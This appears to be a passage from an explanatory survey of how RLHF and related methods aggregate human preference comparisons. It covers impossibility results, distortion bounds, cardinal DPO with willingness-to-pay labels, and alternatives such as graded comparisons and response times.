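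The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, so it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. The remedy also requires a measure of how similar two responses are. If that measure rates a response giving a safe drug dose as very similar to one giving a dangerous dose, because the texts differ by a single digit, the method will treat them as near-duplicates.

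### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the first has the higher Borda count, so the fit in the proof gives it a higher reward. But in practice, developers use one function with shared parameters so that it can score new responses. They then can't set each response's reward separately, so the response every annotator prefers may not get the higher reward.

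Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. They prove that fitting the weights with Bradley–Terry, or with many similar methods, can give the lower reward to a response that everybody prefers. They start with three responses that two groups of annotators rank in opposite orders, and then add a near-copy of each. Both groups agree on which is better in one pair of a response and its near-copy, but the weights that best fit the comparisons they disagree on give the worse of that pair a higher reward.

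Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler example with one annotator, to which we can add numbers. Suppose the annotator gives detail a weight of 0.5 and courtesy a weight of 1:

| Response | Detail | Courtesy | Value to the annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

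The annotator ranks them P, R, Q. Suppose also that the squares of the two fitted weights can't add up to more than 1. The best fit then gives detail a weight of nearly 1 and courtesy a weight of about 0.06, which puts R below Q.

P has much more detail than the other two, so a large weight on detail makes the model predict both comparisons involving P with high confidence. Q and R are so alike that getting their order wrong adds very little to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget, most of which goes to the comparisons that affect the fit most. When annotators disagree, the weights need no explicit limit, because a large reward gap on a disputed comparison raises the loss whichever response it favors.

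They show that more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their parameters, can fail in the same way. The guarantee does hold for weighted sums if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, all compared pairs are equally far apart, and some further assumptions hold.

Other researchers change the fitting method. Ge and colleagues propose a version of the Copeland rule that never overrides a unanimous preference, and the linear-programming method in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives the same guarantee.

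None of this shows that deployed reward models often contradict unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and many developers train the features along with the weights. Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely. But Hollender and Kraiczy point out that the preferences may come from a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and agreement among three principles is much more likely. A reward model could then give the higher score to a response that is worse by all three.

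### Cycles and richer features

If limited features cause this failure, richer ones might help. But Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features also reveal disagreements that no single reward can represent.

Their example has the same win rates as the earlier majority cycle: X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. To match these win rates, each response's reward would have to exceed the next one's by $\ln 2$, about 0.69. The three gaps would then add up to about 2.1, but they have to add up to zero because the cycle ends at the response where it started. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each wins half of its comparisons.

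Suppose now that the features don't distinguish X from Z. Y loses to X as often as it beats Z, so on average Y wins half its comparisons with the pair, and the cycle disappears from view. Dong and colleagues split the reward model's avoidable prediction error into two parts:

- embedding loss, which comes from features that treat different responses as the same
- agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single reward can match

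In the example, the coarse features produce only embedding loss and the full features produce only agreement cost. In tests on synthetic data and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the features became richer. The same split applies to DPO.

Dong and colleagues also conclude that too many features can increase the total error, and they often find the lowest total with an intermediate number of features. But if richer features preserve every distinction that the coarser ones made, a reward model doesn't have to use the extra information, so the best possible fit can't get worse. In the example, the total error is the same with either set of features. An intermediate optimum must therefore have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or the limits that their theorem places on the gaps.

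They also point out, more usefully, that the features determine which responses count as separate options. In Arrow's framework, the options are fixed before anyone votes. A reward model's developer, however, can remove a preference cycle by choosing features that make two of its responses count as the same option, even though the annotators still disagree about those responses.

### Rankings in, magnitudes out

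If annotators always choose the response they prefer, fitting a Bradley–Terry model is a form of ordinal-only aggregation. Someone who thinks that only rankings are meaningful still has reason to object to RLHF, because replacing rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 5 preserves the ranking but changes how often the trained policy gives the top response.

But the success of RLHF doesn't show that this view is wrong, because reward gaps can be useful in training without measuring value. They can reflect how many people agree, how easily annotators spot a difference, or which other responses the developer included.

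Learned reward models therefore have little bearing on the dispute. A developer who accepts only rankings could use the reward model just to pick the best of several responses, though its ranking would still depend on which responses the annotators had compared. A developer who wants to weigh person 3's nine points against everyone else's losses needs evidence of how large those gains and losses are, and can't get it just by fitting numbers to the comparisons.

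## What is lost when only comparisons are collected?

A developer who collects only comparisons can end up choosing a worse model. Even if only the developer's own preferences count, comparing responses one prompt at a time may not reveal which prompts matter most. When many people's preferences count, their comparisons may not reveal which response is better for them on average, even for a single prompt.

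### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove an impossibility theorem about a single developer who ranks whole models. This ranking determines which response the developer prefers on any one prompt, because we can compare two models that differ only in their response to that prompt. An algorithm receives a list of such comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and which one the developer prefers. It also receives a set of feasible models, which the network can represent and which stay close enough to the starting model, and it must pick one of them.

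According to the theorem, no algorithm can pick the developer's favourite feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set, however many comparisons it receives. A possible preference is any ranking of models that satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

The proof needs only two models and two developers. Suppose that the models behave identically except on two prompts. Model 1 does better on a medical question and model 2 does better on a request for a poem. The developers agree about this, and about every other comparison between responses to the same prompt, but they weigh the prompts differently:

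| | Model 1's advantage on the medical question | Model 2's advantage on the poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 100 | 0.2 | Model 1 |
| Developer 2 | 0.2 | 100 | Model 2 |

Both developers would label every pair of responses the same way. A deterministic algorithm given the same comparisons and the same feasible set must give both developers the same answer, and whichever answer it gives is wrong for one of them. If the algorithm instead picks between the two answers by tossing a coin, it is wrong half the time for each developer.

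Collecting magnitudes within each prompt wouldn't solve this, because the two developers could agree even about gambles between responses to the same prompt. The algorithm lacks a way to compare differences in value on one prompt with differences in value on another.

The developer could supply this with another comparison, since "model 1 is better than model 2" is also an ordinal judgment. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem therefore applies only to comparisons within a prompt, although they present it as a limit on ordinal data. Asking which of two improvements matters more would help, but ranking single improvements isn't always enough. If model 1 has one large advantage and model 2 has two small ones, the developer also has to say whether the large one outweighs the two small ones together. Whitfill and Slocum avoid these questions by asking annotators how much they would pay for each improvement.

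### How much does the theorem demand?

The theorem requires an algorithm to succeed for every possible preference, including very strange ones. An algorithm that assumed medical errors matter more than poems would work well for developer 1 but not for developer 2, who cares 500 times as much about the poem. Few real developers are like developer 2, so the theorem doesn't show how often a sensible assumption about which prompts matter would fail in practice.

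The requirement that the algorithm succeed for every feasible set of models is also strong. Comparisons would be enough if every model were feasible, because the algorithm could then choose the best response to each prompt separately. They would also be enough if one feasible model were at least as good as the others on every prompt. The developer needs an exchange rate only when better responses to some prompts mean worse responses to others.

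Whitfill and Slocum look for such conflicts by tracking 100 validation examples while they train a model with DPO. The overall loss falls, but 27 per cent of the prompts end with a higher loss than they started with. This fits their account of training as a series of trade-offs, though it doesn't show that the trade-offs were unavoidable. Some prompts could have got worse because the model generalized badly from its training data.

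Conflicts can also arise within one prompt. A limit on drift might leave only two feasible policies, one that always gives the second-best of three responses and one that gives the best or the worst with equal probability. As with person 3's gambles, a ranking of the responses doesn't determine which policy is better.

The proof also assumes the labels contain no errors. If annotators made errors of the same size on every prompt, enough repeated comparisons could put all the prompts on one scale. However, Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice is a reason not to rely on this.

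The theorem also doesn't establish how much worse the chosen model will be. A rough limit on how much the stakes vary can make comparisons more useful. If no improvement is worth more than three times as much as any other, a model that wins on more than three times as many prompts as its rival must be better overall. If it wins on only twice as many, the developer still can't tell which model is better.

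### The same win rate, different average welfare

Now suppose that several people's preferences count and that they share a common unit of value. We have one prompt, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and unlimited comparisons from people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. All three of these populations produce the same data:

| Population | Win rate of $y$ | Average advantage of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
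| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| One third prefer $y$ by 4, two thirds prefer $y'$ by 1.05 | 50% | 0.63 |
| One third prefer $y'$ by 4, two thirds prefer $y$ by 1.05 | 50% | −0.63 |

In the second population, people in the smaller group choose $y$ about 98.2 per cent of the time, and people in the larger group choose it about 25.9 per cent of the time. The overall win rate is

$$\tfrac13(0.982)+\tfrac23(0.259)\approx 0.50.$$

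But the average advantage of $y$ is $(4-2\times1.05)/3$, or about 0.63. A method that uses only the win rate provides no basis for choosing $y$ here and $y'$ in the third population.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A preference of 1.05 moves someone's chance of choosing a response from 50 to 74 per cent. A preference of 4 is nearly four times as strong but moves that chance only to 98 per cent, because the chance can't go above 100. So strong preferences affect the win rate less than in proportion to their size.

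A link function turns a gap in value into a chance of being chosen. Halpern and colleagues state that win rates identify the response with the higher average value only if this function is linear. If each point of advantage added 10 percentage points to the chance of choosing $y$, the second population would choose it 56.3 per cent of the time, which is 50 per cent plus 10 percentage points for each point of average advantage. The developer could then calculate the average advantage from the win rate. But no link function can stay linear for gaps of every size, because probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1.

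### Measuring the loss as distortion

A developer that can't be sure of finding the best response might still choose one that is nearly as good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how bad that choice can be.

In their model, each user gives every response to a prompt a utility from 0 to 1. A user with utilities $u$ chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),$$

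where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Here $\beta$ measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility, rather than the weakness of the penalty on drift. With $\beta=5$, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time. If the better response is worth only 0.1, the user picks it 62 per cent of the time.

For a given population, we divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve by the average utility that the method achieves. If the best policy would give people 0.6 on average and the method gives them 0.2, the ratio is 3. The method's *distortion* is the largest such ratio over all populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, so a high distortion doesn't come from having too little data.

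Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is about 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, let $\beta$ be 5 and suppose one of 100 responses is special. About 20 per cent of users value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80 per cent value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The special response then has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others averages 0.080.

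With the groups in these proportions, every response wins exactly half its comparisons with every other. The data would look the same whichever response was special, so no method can do better than guessing. If we shuffle the responses at random, any method has a one per cent chance of picking the special one, and the average utility of its pick is about 0.081. The best response has about 2.4 times that utility. The ratio approaches the theoretical limit of 2.5 as we add more responses and weaken the majority's preference.

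The majority's weak preferences count for too much here. A gap in value of 0.1 moves a user's probability of choosing an option 12 percentage points away from an even split, while a gap of 1 moves it 49 points, so a gap ten times as large has only about four times the effect.

### Why Nash learning attains the bound

Nash learning from human feedback trains towards a policy whose responses no other policy's can beat on average. With no limit on how far the policy can drift from its starting point, this is the maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower bound on every method's worst-case distortion, so no method has a better worst case when each user provides one comparison.

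Their proof compares two slopes of the logistic curve. Let $L=1/4$ be its slope at zero, where it is steepest, and let $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$ be its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. With $\beta=5$, $\ell$ is about 0.099. Write $U(\pi)$ for the average utility of policy $\pi$. Because utilities can't be negative, the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats a response from a rival $\pi'$ satisfies

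$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\,\big[L\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\big].$$

The Nash policy $\pi_N$ wins at least half the time against every permitted rival. One of those rivals is the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest average utility, even though nobody knows which policy that is. The left side is therefore at least 0 when we compare $\pi_N$ with $\pi^*$, which gives

$$\frac{U(\pi^*)}{U(\pi_N)}\le\frac{L}{\ell}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

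The argument holds no matter which pairs people compared, as long as the developer learns the win rate of every pair. It also holds for any starting model and any limit on drift, provided that $\pi^*$ is subject to the same limit.

### Why RLHF can do worse

With no limit on drift, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is then at most the square of the bound for Nash learning, and that for large $\beta$ it can be about twice that bound. By their formulas, RLHF's distortion at $\beta=5$ is between about 3.5 and 6.4, compared with 2.5 for Nash learning. DPO gives the same results in their model because it leads to the same policy.

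A limit on drift can make RLHF much worse. Let $\beta$ be 5 again, and consider three responses:

| Response | Utility to 3% of users | Utility to 97% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.194 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.030 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.970 |

If the starting model almost never gives C, the best response, and the limit on drift keeps C rare, the developer effectively has to choose between A and B. A is on average more than six times as good as B, and users prefer it 71 per cent of the time.

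Now suppose C appears in the comparisons several hundred times as often as A or B. The rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. A wins 3.2 per cent of these comparisons, while B wins 3.6 per cent because a few people strongly prefer it. B therefore gets the higher reward, and RLHF trains the model to give B nearly all the time.

Nash learning uses the direct comparison between A and B, so it favours A. Without a limit on drift, RLHF would also do well, because it would choose C.

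The ratio in such examples can grow exponentially with $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 10, B can get a higher reward than A when only one user in 2,000 wants B, and A can then be about 200 times as good on average. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound at any $\beta$ if the developer can choose which responses to pair instead of drawing the two independently.

| | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
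|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about $\beta/2$ | At least about $\beta/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\beta/2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\beta$ and a multiple of $\beta^2$ | Can grow exponentially, or without bound for some choices of pairs |

(The entries describe the worst case for large $\beta$.)

These results show what could happen, but not what usually does. The example with A, B and C requires most comparisons to involve a response that the starting model almost never gives. Developers often collect comparisons of responses from a model similar to the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the responses come from the starting model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies this mismatch between the training data and the starting model's responses.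 It analyses a version of RLHF that caps the rewards, and describes RLHF in its subtitle as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

The theory also treats each prompt separately and assumes that the policy can give any mixture of responses. It therefore leaves out the trade-offs between prompts in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, so a method with low distortion on every prompt could still make those trade-offs badly. It does not cover generalization to pairs that nobody has compared, either. Nash learning needs a win rate for those pairs, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) treats them as even splits in its implementation.

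Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models by fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each, although users bring different prompts and want different things. The top model could therefore be much less useful on average than one ranked below it. The ranking can also depend on how often each pair of models is compared, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

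### Why errors make comparisons more informative

Distortion is an older idea from the study of voting, where the bounds are much worse. Voting theorists usually assume that voters always choose the option they prefer. Gölz and colleagues report that, under this assumption, the distortion of every voting rule grows with the number of options, even if the rule can use randomness, and that the Borda count's distortion is infinite.

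A vote between two options doesn't record how strongly people prefer one to the other. Suppose 51 per cent of people value both options at almost nothing but very slightly prefer $x$, while the other 49 per cent value $y$ at 1 and $x$ at 0. If nobody makes errors, $x$ wins with 51 per cent of the vote, although $y$'s average utility may be thousands of times as high. The votes would be the same if everybody in the majority strongly preferred $x$.

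If people choose with errors instead, the majority's votes split almost evenly, because its members hardly care which option wins. With $\beta=5$, the minority still votes for $y$ more than 99 per cent of the time, so $y$ wins about 74 per cent of all votes. The errors show that most of $x$'s supporters were close to indifferent.

This means, oddly, that more reliable annotators give the developer a weaker guarantee. As $\beta$ increases, people's choices approach error-free votes and the lower bound grows without limit. When $\beta$ is very small, the bound is close to 1, but the win rates are so close to 50 per cent that the developer needs many more comparisons to tell them apart.

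Gölz and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ might be about 4.6, which corresponds to a user who, 1 per cent of the time, chooses the worst possible response over the best. Nash learning's average utility would then be within a factor of about 2.34 of the best achievable. They call this a reasonable guarantee for a worst case, but they assumed the 1 per cent figure rather than measuring it.

All these bounds depend on the errors following the Bradley–Terry formula with the same $\beta$ for everyone. Someone who rejects the Bradley–Terry model as a measure of how much people care has the same reason to doubt the milder bounds.

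### Asking each person for more than one comparison

If each user makes only one comparison, a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per user can distinguish them. Suppose each user compares two pairs of responses, and each pair differs only in that one response is formal and the other casual. Indifferent users will choose the formal response in one pair and the casual response in the other about half the time, while users with strong preferences will nearly always choose the same tone in both.

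Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in a population, under further assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of a response. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also be enough, under suitable assumptions.

However, a developer has to keep track of which answers came from the same person and use a method that takes this into account. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with two or more comparisons per user, their lower bound still holds for any method that rarely chooses a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. RLHF without a limit on drift and Nash learning are both such methods. A slight change to the example with 100 responses makes the special response, which is the best one, lose narrowly to all the others, so these methods will rarely choose it.

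### Is average utility the right benchmark?

Measuring distortion assumes that the goal is the highest average utility. *The Sign Estimator* defends this goal for RLHF by arguing that widely accepted axioms justify adding up users' utilities. But Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known argument of this kind, does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Gölz and colleagues set the weights by assuming that everyone's utilities lie on the same scale from 0 to 1.

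Their ratios also require a meaningful zero. In the example with 100 responses, average utilities of 0.199 and 0.080 give a ratio of 2.5. If we add 1 to everyone's utility for every response, the difference between the averages stays the same but the ratio falls to 1.11. So measuring distortion requires a ratio scale, although finding the response with the highest average requires only a common unit.

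Even someone who accepts these comparisons may want to consider more than the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so the first, which treats people equally, has the higher Nash product. A developer can't identify that response from a single comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues agree that high average utility is not enough to serve a varied population well.

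A strict ordinalist would object to the whole calculation. If the strength of different people's preferences can't be compared, the populations with average advantages of 0.63 and −0.63 don't differ in any way that matters to a collective decision, so a method that treats them alike loses nothing. Distortion gives the ordinalist no reason to collect magnitudes, because it measures the loss in units they reject.

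Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it concerns a single developer and defines the best model by that developer's own ranking. Developer 1 prefers model 1 and developer 2 prefers model 2, so an ordinalist has to agree that an algorithm fails one of them if it gives both the same model.

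## Can people reliably say how much better one response is?

Developers collect comparisons mainly for practical reasons, and few claim that magnitudes are meaningless. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early paper on the method behind RLHF, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that people gave comparisons more consistently than scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same case for language models. Whitfill and Slocum list the usual worries about asking for magnitudes: the answers may be noisy, people may use the scale differently, and the task takes more mental effort. Their theorem shows that comparisons within a prompt can't settle trade-offs between prompts, but magnitudes can help only if people are able to report them.

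### Ratings and comparisons

The simplest way to collect magnitudes is to ask for a score on a scale such as 1 to 5. Suppose a strict annotator and a lenient one both think response $y$ is one point better than $y'$. The strict annotator gives them 3 and 2, and the lenient one gives them 5 and 4. But if the strict annotator rates only $y$ and the lenient one rates only $y'$, $y$ gets 3, $y'$ gets 4, and the worse response comes out ahead. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both responses.

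A short scale also hides differences. Someone who gives two responses 4 out of 5 may still prefer one when they see both together. Averaging the scores can mislead too, because the steps between them may be unequal, as Stevens described.

Ratings can still add something to comparisons. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They tested reward models on prompts unlike those in the training data, using a larger learned reward model in place of human judgment. Best-of-N sampling did worse when they combined scores from two models, one trained on comparisons and one on ratings, than when they used comparisons alone. They attribute this to a shortage of good ratings, since human ratings are hard to collect in large numbers and ratings from language models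 are often poor. But a single network trained on both kinds of data beat all their baselines. The ratings covered several attributes, so the gain may have come from judging the attributes separately and not from the magnitudes.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports a smaller effect from labelling responses as good, normal or bad. Across four model sizes, adding these labels to comparisons changed the average score on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 percentage points. Without one benchmark whose data had leaked into training sets, the gains were 0.3 to 1.0 points. These benchmarks largely test whether a reward model picks the better response, so they would not show most improvements in how well it estimates the size of the gap between responses.

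### Asking people what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for an amount of money instead of a score. Labelers saw two responses to a prompt, put the better one on top, and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Some labelers' answers used a different unit, in which a reference improvement counted as 1, and the dataset includes both kinds of answer.

The dataset covers over 25,000 pairs of responses, taken from Chatbot Arena and from a collection published by the AI company Anthropic. The amounts came from five labelers, some of them undergraduates and the others freelancers who had labeled chatbot responses before. They earned about \$15 an hour, plus bonuses for agreeing with other labelers. They reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just picking a response.

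Some of the amounts make obvious sense. For a question about common data structures, a labeler valued a full answer 6.34 more than a response that was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". For a question about the term "nuclear family", where both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative, the amount was 0.13. Ordinal comparisons would count these two preferences equally, as one win each.

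To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed the DPO objective. For a better response $y'$ and a worse response $y$, DPO works with the implied reward gap

$$g=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_0(y'|x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on drift. Ordinary DPO minimizes $-\ln\sigma(g)$, which always favours a larger gap. Their version, cardinal DPO, minimizes $(g-w)^2$, where $w$ is the amount the labeler gave, after rescaling. With $\lambda=0.1$, an improvement worth 0.1 should multiply the odds of the better response over the worse one by $e$, or about 2.7. An improvement worth 0.5 should multiply them by about 148.

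### Did training on the amounts help?

In one experiment, each labeler judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so the labeler could realistically say which model was better overall. The labeler also compared the two models' responses to each prompt and quantified how much better one was. Whitfill and Slocum then trained only the relative weight of the two models in a mixture, and checked whether the model the labeler preferred overall got more weight.

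Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83.3 per cent. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those, cardinal DPO was right 44 times and ordinary DPO 16 times. (The two numbers add up to more than 48 because either choice counted as right when a labeler was indifferent.)

The amounts predicted the labelers' own trade-offs across prompts better than their comparisons did, which is the study's best evidence that people can report useful magnitudes. But the same people gave the amounts and then their overall preferences, so someone who had just offered a lot for one improvement may have felt they should favour the model that made it. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks.

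They also trained a chatbot with seven billion parameters on the amounts and tested it on new data:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
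| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style. The pattern fits the theory, because cardinal DPO did better on the more important differences and lost some accuracy on style. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the Arena-Hard result as almost 55 per cent more wins, but the increase is only 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost well over nine times in ten. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

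Most of the other figures are close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. They also depend heavily on the penalty $\lambda$, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, cardinal DPO favoured the preferred response 65 per cent of the time and ordinary DPO 50 per cent. At 0.25, both fell to 34 per cent. Cardinal DPO did at least as well as ordinary DPO in every setting, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign of robustness. But they give no margins of error for these comparisons, and in most of them changing the penalty made much more difference than changing the method.

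A third experiment used simulated preferences. A reward model supplied the "true" value of each response. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact differences in value, while ordinary DPO learned only from which response was better. Cardinal DPO's gain in true reward over the starting model was 50 per cent larger, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that magnitudes would be worth collecting even if they could get only a tenth as many of them as ordinal comparisons.

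That conclusion assumes people's magnitudes are as accurate as the simulated ones. Cardinal DPO received error-free values from the same reward model that later graded it. That model was Skywork-Reward, which was originally fitted to comparisons using Bradley–Terry and which Whitfill and Slocum trained further on their own dataset. The experiment shows how useful accurate magnitudes would be, but it doesn't test whether people can provide them.

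### How far can we trust the amounts?

Labelers in the study didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that people give broadly similar answers when the money is real. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor wouldn't matter, because the unit is arbitrary, but it would be a problem if labelers exaggerated more for some prompts than for others, for instance because offering little to prevent a medical error sounds callous.

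The method also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler. Suppose someone has \$200 to spend, and the value of their money is the logarithm of how much they have left. Losing \$100 then reduces that value by about 138 times as much as losing \$1. So an improvement they would pay at most \$100 for is worth about 138 times as much to them as one they would pay at most \$1 for, although the dollar amounts differ only by a factor of 100. This is less of a problem when all the amounts are small compared with what the labeler has.

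Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put all the labelers on one scale. They justify this with their result that multiplying all rewards by one constant changes nothing. But this procedure uses a different constant for each labeler. If one labeler offers \$10 and \$30 for two medical corrections and another offers \$0.10 and \$0.30 for two changes of style, the two labelers' rescaled amounts are identical.

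The labelers agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small separate set of pairs. If this figure refers to which response was better, even their comparisons were noisy. We can't tell from it how closely two labelers would agree on how much better a response was, or whether one labeler would give the same amount a month later.

Labelers can't put a value on errors they don't notice, but this distorts dollar amounts less than it distorts choice frequencies. In the earlier example, labelers noticed dangerous medical advice 60 per cent of the time and a spelling mistake 99 per cent of the time, so Bradley–Terry treated the spelling mistake as worse. If they would pay \$100 to avoid the dangerous advice and \$1 to avoid the spelling mistake, and nothing for an error they miss, the average amounts are \$60 and \$0.99, which puts the errors in the right order.

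### Graded comparisons and best-of-three choices

A developer can ask people for something less precise than exactly how much better one response is. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study how much we can learn from very few questions per person. They describe each response by its features and each person by a vector of weights on those features. They assume that every weight vector has length 1 and that, for any direction, the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in that direction.

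One comparison per person is then enough to find the population's average weights. Suppose the pairs of responses differ in random directions, and each difference in features between the chosen and rejected response is scaled to length 1. On average, these differences point towards the person's weights, because the parts perpendicular to the weights cancel out. With two features, the average is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, times the person's vector of weights. This factor is the same for everybody, so averaging over many people gives about 0.64 times the population's average weights.

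This result is consistent with the earlier examples, in which populations with the same win rate had different average welfare, because those examples used only one pair of responses, while here the developer can ask about every direction. The result also depends on the assumption of length 1, which gives everybody the same total strength of preference. Somebody who cared a hundred times as much about everything would make exactly the same error-free choices, so the developer couldn't detect the difference from comparisons.

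However, one comparison per person can't show how divided people are. Suppose half the people in one population like formal responses and the other half dislike them just as much, while another population is split the same way over long responses. In both populations, every response wins half its comparisons. But a formal response of ordinary length pleases half the first population and annoys the other half, while nobody in the second population cares about it.

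If the developer asks people whether they *strongly* prefer the formal response, half the first population will say yes and nobody in the second will. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded question of this kind per person can reveal the full distribution of weights, just as two ordinary comparisons can. They point out that people find it easier to say "strongly" or "weakly" than to give a number, and that many datasets already include such answers. But this only works if "strongly" refers to the same difference in utility for everyone. If one person uses the word freely and another almost never does, the developer will mistake a difference in how they use it for a difference in their preferences.

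Allowing ties is similar to asking about a very low threshold, because it separates people who don't care from people who hold opposite views. But a tie can also mean that someone can't rank the responses.

Another option is to show three responses and ask for the best. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which someone who likes one response may be more likely to like another. They prove that pairwise comparisons can't identify these correlations. If all the responses have the same average utility, people split evenly on every pair, whatever the correlations are.

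If people pick the best of three responses, a developer can use their choices to work out the average utility of each response and the correlations between the responses' utilities, though not the zero point or unit of their shared scale. Suppose two of the responses are near-duplicates, the third is unrelated, and all three have the same average utility and spread. People who like one near-duplicate also like the other, so each near-duplicate gets about a quarter of the choices and the third response gets half. If the three utilities were independent, each response would get a third.

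This still doesn't measure how strongly each person feels, because rescaling one person's utilities wouldn't change that person's choices. The developer can estimate average utilities only by assuming that utilities are normally distributed across the population.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate a population's average preference from one choice per person. It relies on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up over time with random fluctuations. A person chooses one response when the total reaches $b$ and the other when it reaches $-b$. The average speed of this build-up, $v$, is the difference in utility between the responses.

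If we ignore the times, the model gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with a probability of $\sigma(2bv)$ of choosing the first response. The average time to decide is

$$\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv),$$

or $b^2$ if the person is indifferent. With $b=1$, raising $v$ from 4 to 8 hardly affects the choice, because the person already picks the better response more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it halves the average time from 0.25 to 0.125.

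We can try this on the three populations that all gave $y$ a win rate of 50 per cent. Setting $b$ to 0.5 makes the choice probabilities match the earlier ones:

| Population | Average time when choosing $y$ | Average time when choosing $y'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third prefer $y$ by 4, two thirds prefer $y'$ by 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| One third prefer $y'$ by 4, two thirds prefer $y$ by 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

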